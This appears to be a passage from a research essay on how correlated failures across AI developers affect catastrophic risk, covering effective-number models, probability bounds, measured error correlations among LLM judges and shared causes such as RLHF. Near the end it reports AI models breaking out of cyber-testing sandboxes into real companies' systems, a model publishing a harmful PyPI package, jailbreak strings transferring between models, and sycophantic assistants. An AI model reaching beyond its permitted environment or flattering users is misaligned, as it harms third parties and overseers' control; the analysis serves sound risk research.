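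Developers usually want a joint probability, and the Kish number does not determine one. The beta-factor model with beta = 0.5 and the beta distribution with the same rho both give a Kish number of 1.9. But the probability of at least one failure was 44.7% under the beta-factor model and 27.1% under the beta distribution, and the probability that every attempt failed was 5.0% and 1.1%. Putting 1.9 into the formula for independent attempts gives a probability of at least one failure of 1 − 0.9^1.9, or 18.1%, well below the value under either model. Each joint probability needs its own equivalent number of independent attempts, found by matching that probability instead of a variance.

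The variance of an average depends only on how often each developer fails and how often each pair fails together, but the probability that all ten developers fail also depends on how often three or more fail together.

The gap is most extreme when exactly one of the ten developers fails. Every pair then has a correlation of −1/9, so the design effect is 1 − 9/9, or zero, and the Kish number is infinite. The share that fails is always 10%, so the average has no variance, yet a catastrophe is certain.

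## Why one correlation gives several answers

The beta-factor and shared-difficulty examples have the same Kish number but different joint failure probabilities. Converting each probability into an equivalent number of independent attempts shows how far apart the two models are.

### The any-failure and all-failure equivalents

Suppose m independent attempts would give the same any-failure probability, P_any, as the ten correlated ones. Then 1 − (1 − p)^m = P_any, and solving for m gives

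any-failure equivalent = ln(1 − P_any) / ln(1 − p).

Setting p^m equal to the all-failure probability, P_all, gives in the same way

all-failure equivalent = ln(P_all) / ln(p).

Neither number has to be whole. The table shows both for ten developers with p = 0.1 and rho = 0.474. The beta-factor column uses beta = 0.5, and the shared-difficulty column uses the beta distribution with a = 1/9 and b = 1.

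| Measure | Beta-factor model | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten fails | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Any-failure equivalent | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| All ten fail | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| All-failure equivalent | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Kish effective number | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A higher any-failure equivalent means a greater chance that at least one attempt fails, while a higher all-failure equivalent means a smaller chance that every attempt fails. Shared difficulty is therefore the less dangerous of the two models on both measures, although both have the same Kish number.

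The gap widens as developers join. In the beta-factor model, each developer after the first adds ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) to the any-failure equivalent, where q is the probability of failing from a separate cause. Here that is 0.51 per developer, so the equivalent grows without limit. With a hundred developers, the any-failure equivalent would be 51.8 in the beta-factor model and 5.4 under shared difficulty, while the Kish number would be 2.1 in both. The all-failure equivalent would rise to 3.0 under shared difficulty but stay at 1.3 in the beta-factor model, because the probability that all developers fail can't fall below the probability of the shared cause.

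### Why 1.9 is the wrong number to use

Treating the Kish number as 1.9 independent developers gives an any-failure probability of 18.1%, which is about two-thirds of the shared-difficulty figure and well under half of the beta-factor figure. It also gives an all-failure probability of 0.1^1.9, or 1.3%, which happens to be close to the shared-difficulty figure of 1.1% but is only a quarter of the beta-factor figure.

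The any-failure figure comes out too low because the Kish number matches a variance. The ten developers have one failure on average, so an outcome with exactly one failure adds nothing to the variance. In the beta-factor model that outcome has a probability of 30.7%, which is most of the 44.7% chance of at least one failure. If one failed system is enough for a catastrophe, the Kish number does not account for the most common way for it to happen.

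### What pairs leave open

With p = 0.1 and rho = 0.474, any two given developers both fail with probability 5.26%. These values don't determine the probability that three or more given developers all fail, so the probability that at least one developer fails can vary.

Let K be the number of developers that fail. K averages 1. The ten developers form 90 pairs if each pair counts in both orders, so K(K − 1), the number of failed pairs counted that way, averages 90 × 0.0526, or 4.74. Now consider K(11 − K), which equals 10K − K(K − 1) and therefore averages 10 − 4.74, or 5.26. It is 0 when nobody fails and 10 when one developer fails. It rises to 30 when five or six fail and falls back to 10 when all ten do. Every outcome with a failure thus contributes between 10 and 30 to the average, so 5.26 must lie between 10 and 30 times the any-failure probability. Dividing 5.26 by 30 and by 10 gives

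17.5% ≤ any-failure probability ≤ 52.6%.

Both ends of the range are attainable. At the lower end, exactly five developers fail with probability 5.3%, six fail with probability 12.3%, and otherwise nobody does. At the upper end, exactly one fails with probability 47.4% and all ten fail with probability 5.3%. Neither case requires the developers to differ from one another. Sibuya (1991) points out in *Bonferroni-Type Inequalities* that the number of events that occur can follow any distribution from 0 to n even if the events are interchangeable. One can draw the number of failures first and then pick that many developers at random.

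The probability that all the developers fail cannot exceed the 5.26% chance that two given developers both fail. The pair data are consistent with any value from 0 to 5.26%, inclusive.

For other numbers there are general formulas. Let S_1 be the sum of the developers' failure probabilities and S_2 the sum, over all pairs, of the probability that both fail. With i equal to one plus the whole-number part of 2S_2 / S_1,

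lowest any-failure probability = 2S_1 / (i + 1) − 2S_2 / (i(i + 1))

highest any-failure probability = S_1 − 2S_2 / n, or 1 if that is smaller.

In the example, S_1 is 1, S_2 is 2.37 and i is 5. In *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, Boros credits the lower formula to Dawson and Sankoff (1967) and the upper one to Kwerel, among others. In *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information*, Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) construct events that reach the lower bound, which proves that no better one is possible from S_1 and S_2 alone.

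When rho is zero, any two developers are independent, but a group of ten need not be. For ten developers, S_2 is 0.45, and the probability of any failure can be anywhere from 55% to 91%, compared with 65.1% under full independence. The probability that all ten fail can be as high as 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent developers. Finding no correlation between pairs therefore does not rule out a rare cause that makes everyone fail.

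### Assuming a common difficulty

A world in which either nobody fails or exactly five or six developers fail is possible but implausible. The range of possible answers narrows if developers fail independently given a common level of difficulty, theta. The beta-factor model also satisfies this assumption, since its shared cause is equivalent to a small chance that theta is 1. Under this assumption, P and rho determine the mean and variance of theta but not the rest of its distribution.

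For a given mean and variance of theta, the probability that at least one developer fails and the probability that all ten fail both reach their extremes when theta takes only two values, one of which is 0 or 1. Both are lowest when theta is 0 with probability 81% and 0.526 with probability 19%. At least one developer then fails with probability 19.0%, and all ten fail with probability 0.03%. Both are highest when theta is 1 with probability 5% and 0.053 otherwise. This is the beta-factor model, and it gives 44.7% and 5.0% respectively. The Kish shortcut gives 18.1% for at least one failure, which is below the minimum for any model with this mean and variance.

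The beta-factor model gave close to the lowest any-failure probability earlier, when the comparison held fixed the share of failures that come from shared causes. With rho fixed instead, it gives the highest any-failure probability that a common difficulty permits. A cause that affects only some of the developers produces less correlation per failure, so it must account for more of each developer's failures to reach the same rho, which leaves fewer separate failures. Whether the model gives a cautious estimate of the any-failure probability therefore depends on whether the analyst started from a measured correlation or from the share of failures that come from shared causes.

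### Two models of the same reviewers

Ghanem and Al-Bander had this problem with their AI auditors. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, objected that the pair data did not establish the 4.6% floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander then fitted a shared-difficulty model to the same p of 0.1 and rho of 0.4375. The table gives the probability that every reviewer misses a fault.

| Reviewers | Beta-factor model | Shared difficulty |
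|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two models match for one and two reviewers because both were fitted to those values, but they give different results for three. Of the two, only the beta-factor model has a floor, meaning a joint failure probability that adding reviewers cannot reduce further. A third model, with a floor of 1%, fits the pair data equally well and gives 3.33% for three reviewers.

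The difference affects the practical advice. Under the beta-factor model, one independent auditor, who would leave 1% of faults undetected, catches more than any number of similar ones. Under shared difficulty, nine similar reviewers do slightly better than that auditor, leaving 0.94%. Ghanem and Al-Bander still think some floor on undetected faults is likely if certain faults defeat every reviewer built on the same family of models, as a malicious instruction hidden in a document might. That is plausible, but the argument is based on how such attacks work, not on the correlation.

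### Thirty components with the same pairwise dependence

The same thing happens with industrial failure models, and more strongly in larger systems. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, studied when to repair networks of up to 30 components, several of which can fail at once. To compare six models of shared failure fairly, they gave each the same pairwise beta factor, which is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from events that also disable a particular other component. All six models therefore describe any two components identically.

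In the model that applies the ordinary beta factor to the whole system, components either fail one at a time or all fail at once. In the binomial failure rate model, occasional shocks hit the system, and each working component fails with a fixed probability, independently of the others. These two models gave the most extreme results. The table gives the average number of components that fail at the moment of the first failure in a system of 30, at three levels of dependence that Lagos and Ávila call realistic, poorly separated and stressed.

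| Pairwise beta factor | Components lost at the first failure, whole-system shocks | Components lost at the first failure, binomial shocks | Any-failure equivalent of the 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 | 28.6 or 15.7 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 | 24.2 or 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 | 15.5 or 2.0 |

The last column follows from the others. Every component fails at the same rate in every model, so if failures come in larger batches, they must come less often. In these models, the any-failure equivalent equals 30 divided by the average size of the first batch. At a pairwise beta factor of 50%, the first failure comes on average after about 6% of a component's mean lifetime under whole-system shocks, and after 50% under binomial shocks. But the whole-system model has a steady risk of losing all 30 components to one shock, while a single binomial shock has about a one-in-a-billion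 chance of causing that.

The choice of model matters more in larger groups, and it can matter even when pairs are only weakly dependent. With a pairwise beta factor of 5%, the any-failure equivalents of ten components are about 9.6 and 8.0 under the two models, a small difference. For 30 components they are 28.6 and 15.7.

### Data that would tell the models apart

The models first differ at three units, so the easiest useful evidence to collect is how often a third unit fails when two already have. In the example with ten developers, the third fails 95% of the time in the beta-factor model and 68% of the time in the shared-difficulty model.

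Testers could measure this for AI reviewers by planting faults, since a fault that everyone misses would otherwise go unnoticed. With the figures from Ghanem and Al-Bander, about 400 planted faults would yield 20 that two given reviewers both missed. If a third reviewer missed 17 or more of those 20, the beta-factor model would be the better choice, and this rule would pick the wrong model less than 5% of the time whichever was true. Telling a floor of 1% from no floor is much harder. The third reviewer would miss 67% of the double misses with the floor and 65% without it, so an equally reliable test would need roughly 70,000 planted faults. Larger panels would help, because a floor is easiest to detect when there are enough reviewers to make other joint misses rare.

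Data on triples also tighten the bounds. If every group of three among the ten developers had a 5.0% chance of all failing, as in the beta-factor model, the any-failure probability would have to lie between 43.7% and 50.6%, and the all-failure probability between 3.3% and 5.0%. If that chance were 3.6%, as under shared difficulty, the ranges would be 21.2% to 36.0% and 0 to 3.0%. The ranges for the two cases don't overlap, so data on triples would distinguish them without a choice of model. The any-failure figures come from formulas that Boros lists, although the index he prints for the upper bound is one too low, which gives a valid but slightly looser bound. *Most stringent bounds on the probability of the union and intersection* (1975) extends the approach to groups of any size.

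Studies of failure often collect data on how many failures occur together, then discard it. When 27 programs run on the same inputs, as in the Knight–Leveson experiment, a table of the number of inputs on which one program failed, two failed, three failed and so on contains all the information in the average correlation, and also shows how often three programs fail together. No such table exists for AI developers.

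### Reporting a range

Without data on larger groups, we should report a range and the assumption that produced it. The table gives ranges for ten developers with p = 0.1 at three values of rho. The ranges under "pairs only" require no assumptions beyond p and rho, while those under "common difficulty" also require that developers fail independently given theta.

| Rho | At least one fails, pairs only | At least one fails, common difficulty | All ten fail, pairs only | All ten fail, common difficulty |
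|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% to 91.0% | 65.1% | 0 to 1.0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 29.0% to 74.8% | 34.4% to 57.5% | 0 to 2.8% | 1 in a million to 2.2% |
| 0.474 | 17.5% to 52.6% | 19.0% to 44.7% | 0 to 5.3% | 0.03% to 5.0% |

The common-difficulty columns are more useful for most purposes, but they exclude negatively related failures. The wider range is better for anyone who expects such failures.

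Rho is uncertain too, which adds to the uncertainty about which model to use. An analyst who thinks rho is between 0.2 and 0.474, and assumes a common difficulty, should report a range of 19.0% to 57.5% for the any-failure probability. If someone needs a single figure, the analyst should name the model used to calculate it.

Knowing which developers are correlated can shrink the range without any data on triples. In the earlier example, five developers share a supplier and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while every other pair is uncorrelated. The average rho of 0.2 alone gives a range of 29.0% to 74.8%. A sharper upper bound, which Boros credits to Hunter and Worsley, adds up the developers' failure probabilities and subtracts the joint failure probabilities of nine pairs. These pairs must link all ten developers into one network without loops, and they are chosen to make the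 subtraction as large as possible. This lowers the upper limit to 58.6%. A lower bound that Yang and colleagues describe, which uses each developer's own total of joint probabilities, raises the lower limit to 37.3%. For ten developers, a computer can find the exact limits by linear programming over all 1,024 combinations of outcomes, though the number of combinations doubles with each additional developer.

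How much these refinements matter depends on which risk is being estimated. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.1, with rho still 0.474 and a common difficulty, the any-failure probability would lie between 2.1% and 5.6%, compared with 19.0% to 44.7%. These ranges do not overlap, so getting p right matters more here than choosing the right model. The all-failure probability would lie between 0.001% and 0.48%, compared with 0.03% to 5.0%. These ranges overlap, and the highest value in each is more than a hundred times the lowest, so here the choice of model matters more than a tenfold error in p.

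## Measured correlation between AI models

Nobody can measure how strongly developers' catastrophic failures are correlated, because none has happened. Correlation between AI models is much easier to measure. A researcher gives the same questions to models from several companies, marks each answer right or wrong, and calculates rho from the results. Most of the correlations measured so far lie between 0.3 and 0.5. At those values, the Kish formula implies that even a large panel of models is equivalent to only two or three independent ones.

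### Nine judges on a thousand questions

Kohli's study of AI judges is the most useful for joint failures, because it reports how often all the judges were right and how often all were wrong on the same question. The judges were language models that read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and a judge was counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer.

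Kohli drew 1,000 questions in equal parts from those with high, moderate and low human agreement. The nine judges came from seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. All seven are among the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades.

The judges' error rates ran from 28.2% to 35.6%, with a mean of 32.48%. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, and the Kish number was 2.18. (Ghanem and Al-Bander's rho of about 0.44 for AI auditors is what the formula gives after rounding 2.18 down to 2.)

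All nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. At least one judge therefore made an error on 71.0% of the questions, and the two equivalents are

any-failure equivalent = ln(0.290) / ln(1 − 0.3248) = 3.2

all-failure equivalent = ln(0.051) / ln(0.3248) = 2.6.

Both are higher than the Kish number. Treating the panel as 2.18 independent judges would give a 57.5% chance of at least one error, which is too low, and an 8.6% chance that every judge errs, which is too high.

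The table also tests the models of joint failure by comparing the two counts with each model's predictions for nine judges with the same average error rate and, except under independence, the same average correlation.

| | Questions all nine get right | Questions all nine get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 290 | 51 |
| Independent errors | 29 | 0.04 |
| Beta-factor model | 116 | 158 |
| Shared difficulty, beta distribution | 288 | 47 |

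The shared-difficulty model predicts both counts to within four questions, although neither was used to fit it. The beta-factor model predicts three times too many questions that every judge gets wrong, because it attributes all the correlation to causes that make them all fail.

Human disagreement over the questions does not explain most of the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli sorted the questions into three groups by how much people disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. If human disagreement explained the correlation, the shuffled errors would have stayed about as correlated as before, but the average correlation fell to 0.06. Shared habits, such as answering "contradiction" too readily, accounted for about half of the cases in which all nine judges were wrong.

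Some of those 51 joint errors are debatable. On 22 of the questions, fewer than half of the people chose the most common answer, so the "correct" label was only the most popular of three. Across all 51, an average of about 35% of people chose the panel's answer.

The correlation changed little when Kohli varied the test. It was 0.354 and 0.328 on two other sets of questions about sentences, and 0.440 when the judges chose the better of two replies to a user. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels left it between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

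### Larger panels

Li and colleagues used the same three collections of sentence questions with 32 judges. By the Kish formula, their panel was equivalent to 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes, fewer on every collection than the 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 for Kohli's nine judges. The formula implies average correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48 among the 32 judges, so the larger pool must have contained models that resembled each other more. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was equivalent to only 1.68 independent votes.

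Choosing only the most accurate models made panels less diverse. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases, they found a replacement that raised both the panel's accuracy and its diversity. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the ones they added ranked between 15th and 32nd.

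Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran 21 judges on 12,726 product descriptions in *SynthAVE*. Each judge had to decide whether a claim about a product, such as its colour, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine from the text. The judges were seven models from different companies, each with three sets of instructions. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between judges that used different ones. Overall it was 0.36, which gives a Kish number of 2.6. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.34 would have a Kish number of 2.3, so the 14 extra judges added about 0.3.

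All 21 judges on the same panel were right on 4,612 products, or 36.2%, and the average judge was right 88.0% of the time. The any-failure equivalent, the number of independent judges of average accuracy that would have the same chance of at least one error, is ln(0.362) / ln(0.88), or 7.9. This is three times the Kish number.

Neither model of joint failure predicts this panel's errors well. Given the panel's average error rate and correlation, the shared-difficulty model predicts at least one error on 46% of products, and the beta-factor model predicts 82%. The observed share was 64%. The models probably miss because the judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, and a weak judge makes many errors that no other judge makes. The shared-difficulty model may fit Kohli's panel closely partly because that panel's nine judges had similar error rates.

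### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Several of these papers cite the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate looks like a correlation but isn't one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured it for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from a public leaderboard. The rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

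These percentages cover only cases where both models failed. They don't measure how often both fail, which rho and the joint probabilities depend on.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two questions in one measure. It starts with error consistency, a measure from image recognition research. Error consistency takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected from independent models, and divides by the largest possible excess. If the models have the same error rate, error consistency equals rho.

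Subtracting the agreement expected by chance is necessary because accurate models often agree even when they are independent. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. For two independent models that are each right half the time, the figure is 50%.

Goel and colleagues made two changes to this measure. They counted different wrong answers as disagreement, and they used the probability that a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. When each model simply picks one answer, their measure is

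(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates divided by the number of wrong options. The table applies it to two models that each get 30% of four-option questions wrong, so chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52.

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer when both err | Correlation of errors (rho) | Goel and colleagues' measure |
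|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 60% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 33% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The models in the first row give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, matching the rate Kim and colleagues found, yet they fail independently. For catastrophic risk, rho is the relevant column, since two failed AI systems cause two catastrophes whether or not their developers made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues' measure is more useful for deciding whether one model can check another, because two models that make different mistakes will at least disagree.

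*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so they all failed together on only 1.6%.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 companies, each of which used a language model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. In the simulation about 20% had none, so the all-failure equivalent of the 20 companies was about 5.6. Rejection is not always an error, since some applicants may be unsuited to the job, and good judges would agree about them.

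### Difficulty and the answer key

Researchers often try to remove the correlation that comes from shared difficulty. This makes sense for testing whether two models share peculiar flaws, but a forecast of joint failures should include that correlation, because shared difficulty also causes models to fail together.

The choice of questions affects the correlation. In Kohli's study, counting only the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed raised the Kish number from 2.18 to 2.67, which corresponds to a fall in correlation from about 0.39 to 0.30.

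Kohli's comparison with people gives a rough idea of how much correlation comes from question difficulty alone. He simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the hundred human answers to each question. The simulated people answered each question independently, so any correlation between them came from some questions being harder than others. Their Kish numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 correspond to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 for AI judges on the same questions.

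Kim and colleagues concede that their comparison with random guessing also ignores differences in how tempting the wrong answers are. If one of the three wrong options is much more plausible, models with nothing in common will often choose it, so 33% is too low a baseline.

Errors in the answer key also create correlation, because a wrong key marks every correct answer as wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its test got wrong. Some may have been too hard for the models of the time. On others, nearly all the models gave the same answer, so a faulty key is possible.

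The same problem affects the highest correlation that Kim and colleagues report. Twenty models scored how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the scores with human ratings. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, even for models from different companies. But if a human rater was too generous to one applicant, every model's score for that applicant would look too low, which would make the models' errors look correlated.

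Li and colleagues measured a related effect by varying how many human answers they used as the reference. When they used five answers per question instead of a hundred, the effective size of their panel fell from 4.2 to 3.4, on a measure of how varied the judges' errors were.

The labels in the Amazon study probably have the opposite effect, because they hide some of the judges' joint errors. For 89% of products, the panel's majority matched the label that the product generator had assigned, and the researchers accepted that label without review. An expert who checked 400 of these products disagreed with the label on 12. When an unreviewed label is wrong, the study counts the judges who chose it as right and the dissenters as wrong.

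### Which models fail together

Two models from the same company make more similar errors than two from different companies, but the difference is often small. In Kohli's panel, the two same-company pairs had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.389. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different companies, including 0.603 for Anthropic's and Google's. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the Kish number to 1.93. Scarinci and colleagues found a larger gap, but their 0.53 is for a model compared with itself under different instructions.

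Accuracy is a more consistent predictor. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5 points. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and a trend across models of different quality at one time might not continue as models improve.

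Company and accuracy are crude ways to predict whether two models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a predictor in the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a text compressor to compare them. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Their distance is

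(size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger.

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 together have a distance of 80/120, or 0.67. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the bytes in each text and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled texts accounted for. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text rather than which characters they use.

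Pairs of models with less similar writing shared fewer failures on ten unrelated tests, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between writing distance and shared failure averaged −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on all ten tests. Shared failure here means that both models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance and the popularity of each wrong option would produce. This measure therefore mixes the two quantities in the table of invented pairs.

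The relationship is consistent but weak. The chance-corrected rate of shared failure was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086, still above chance, for the fifth with the least similar. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that write differently makes a group safer, so the measure is more promising as a quick screening tool than as a way to estimate rho.

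### From test questions to catastrophes

The strongest reason to apply these figures to developers is that the errors of Kohli's judges, which seven leading companies built separately, were nearly as correlated as those of two models from one company. If the flaws these models share also affect how they behave when they are powerful, separate ownership will not make their failures independent. Goel and colleagues add an example from safety research. Training a model to forget dangerous knowledge was supposed to complement training it to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two methods function in similar ways.

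The correlation was also slightly higher on the task where errors were less common. The judges' majority answer was wrong 28% of the time on Kohli's main test and 7% of the time when they chose between two replies. The higher correlation on the second task is mild evidence that rho would not vanish at lower failure rates.

An error rate of 7% is still very high for catastrophic failures, and rho can change a great deal as failures become rarer. Suppose a model or developer fails when the sum of many influences, some shared and some separate, passes a threshold. If these sums are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.59 between them reproduces Kohli's figures. Raising the threshold then makes failure rarer without changing the mixture of influences.

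| Failure probability (p) | Rho | Chance that B fails if A does | Same chance, relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | 0.39 | 59% | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 38% | 3.8 times |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 18% | 18 times |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 9% | 90 times |

Rho falls by more than three-quarters between the first row and the last, even though the underlying dependence stays the same and only the threshold changes. Using rho = 0.39 at p = 0.001 would overstate the joint risk about fourfold, while assuming independence would understate it ninetyfold. Under other assumptions, such as a single flaw accounting for most catastrophic failures, rho could be higher for rare failures than for common ones.

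The figures also leave out the correlation that comes from not knowing how hard alignment is, which would add to any correlation that carries over from the tests.

Models and development projects are also different kinds of unit. A model on a test answers alone, its errors have no consequences, and every error is counted. A developer can test a system, delay it or decide not to release it, and may release several models or copy a rival's precaution. A catastrophic failure happens only if a problem gets past all of these checks.

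Such checks could raise or lower the correlation. If each company's tests catch different flaws, the failures that remain will be less correlated than the raw errors. But Knight and Leveson suspected that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones, in which case the remaining failures would be more correlated. The experiments on AI models cannot settle this, because they measure errors before developers have had a chance to fix them.

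The measurements make a rho of zero hard to defend for developers whose systems resemble today's language models, but they don't justify using 0.39 or any other single value. At p = 0.1, the threshold calculation would reduce Kohli's figure to about 0.32, while uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment could raise the total well above 0.39. Better evidence would come from failures closer to the ones that matter. For example, researchers could record whether an attack that defeats one company's safeguards also defeats the others', covering enough companies at once to show how often three or more fail together.

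## What makes AI developers fail together

Correlated test errors show that AI models often go wrong together, but not why, and the reason matters when deciding whether catastrophic failures would coincide too. When reactor units fail together, the NRC's guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, call for an analyst to record the cause, which explains why a unit failed, separately from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause reached several units. If damp air ruins the controls of two pumps in the same room, the damp is the cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. Drying the air would remove the cause, while moving one pump to another room would remove the coupling factor, so the damp could ruin only one pump.

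### Hardware, operation and environment

Analysts who follow the guidelines sort coupling factors into three classes. Hardware coupling comes from a common design, manufacturer or set of parts. In 2006, a short circuit near the Swedish reactor Forsmark 1 sent a voltage surge into four backup power supplies of the same design. Two of them shut down, so two of the four emergency diesel generators delivered no power.

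Operation coupling comes from shared staff, procedures or schedules. When the accident at Three Mile Island began in 1979, the valves on both emergency feedwater lines were shut, probably because workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and not reopened them. The pumps ran, but for eight minutes no water reached the steam generators.

Environment coupling comes from a shared location or surroundings. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the emergency generators. An air-cooled generator at reactor 6 kept working because it stood higher and did not need seawater.

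These classes also work for AI developers, if "hardware" includes everything that goes into a model.

### What goes into a model

Nearly all leading general-purpose AI systems are neural networks trained first on a huge body of text and then on feedback. The usual feedback method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a default ingredient of many developers' training.

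RLHF works only if the people who compare answers can recognise good ones, and their mistakes have led to the same fault at several companies. In a 2023 paper that Dung and Mai cite, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, partly because people sometimes preferred a well-written, agreeable answer to a correct one. The shared training method was the coupling factor that carried this preference into the assistants at all three companies.

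Developers also start from much of the same text. OpenAI reported that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta reported 67% for its first Llama model in 2023. Companies have since published much less about their data, so outsiders can't measure the current overlap. Each company filters the text in its own way, which weakens the coupling.

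Some developers train their models on a rival model's outputs, which can carry over weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that defeated the safety training of open models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked much more often on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suggested this may be because one of the open models had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

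This kind of inheritance seems to have limits. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained one model on number sequences that another had written. The first model picked up unrelated preferences from the second, such as a liking for owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. Rival developers usually start from different base models, so such hidden traits would spread mainly among companies that build on the same open model.

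Software suppliers are another hardware factor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a harmful package an Anthropic model had published on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. These systems had little in common except that they installed software from PyPI. Most AI developers also install software from PyPI, but a bad package would reach only those who installed it before someone removed it.

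Developers fall into smaller groups according to the chips and cloud services they use. Google designs its own AI chips and most others rely mainly on Nvidia's, while Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A fault at one of these suppliers is more likely to interrupt a developer's work than to make its AI system dangerous, so sharing a supplier probably adds little to the correlation between catastrophic failures.

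### One contractor and four developers

Developers also share people and procedures. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper that launched modern RLHF. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, and another, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Researchers who move take their assumptions with them, but developers could also have learned the method from the published paper, so it is hard to tell how much the moves added to the similarity between developers.

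The clearest example of operation coupling comes from outside testing. Developers hire contractors to test before release whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises run by one such contractor, the Israeli security company Irregular. The models were supposed to attack invented companies inside a simulated network. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

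All three breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July happened in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, in another exercise Irregular had built. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it of a similar case and of related incidents at other companies. Meta's case became public that week, and CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta has not confirmed a further claim that its model altered the other company's internal systems.

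Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), an Irregular spokesperson attributes the incidents at the other developers to the same security issues.

The accounts disagree about how much the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single exercise, in which an invented company's name accidentally matched a real website. Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents came from a different exercise. Both accounts could be mostly right. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe a name clash, but two of Anthropic's first three breaches did not involve one and shared only the open internet connection. Google's model entered three companies, which is also more than one would expect from a single name clash.

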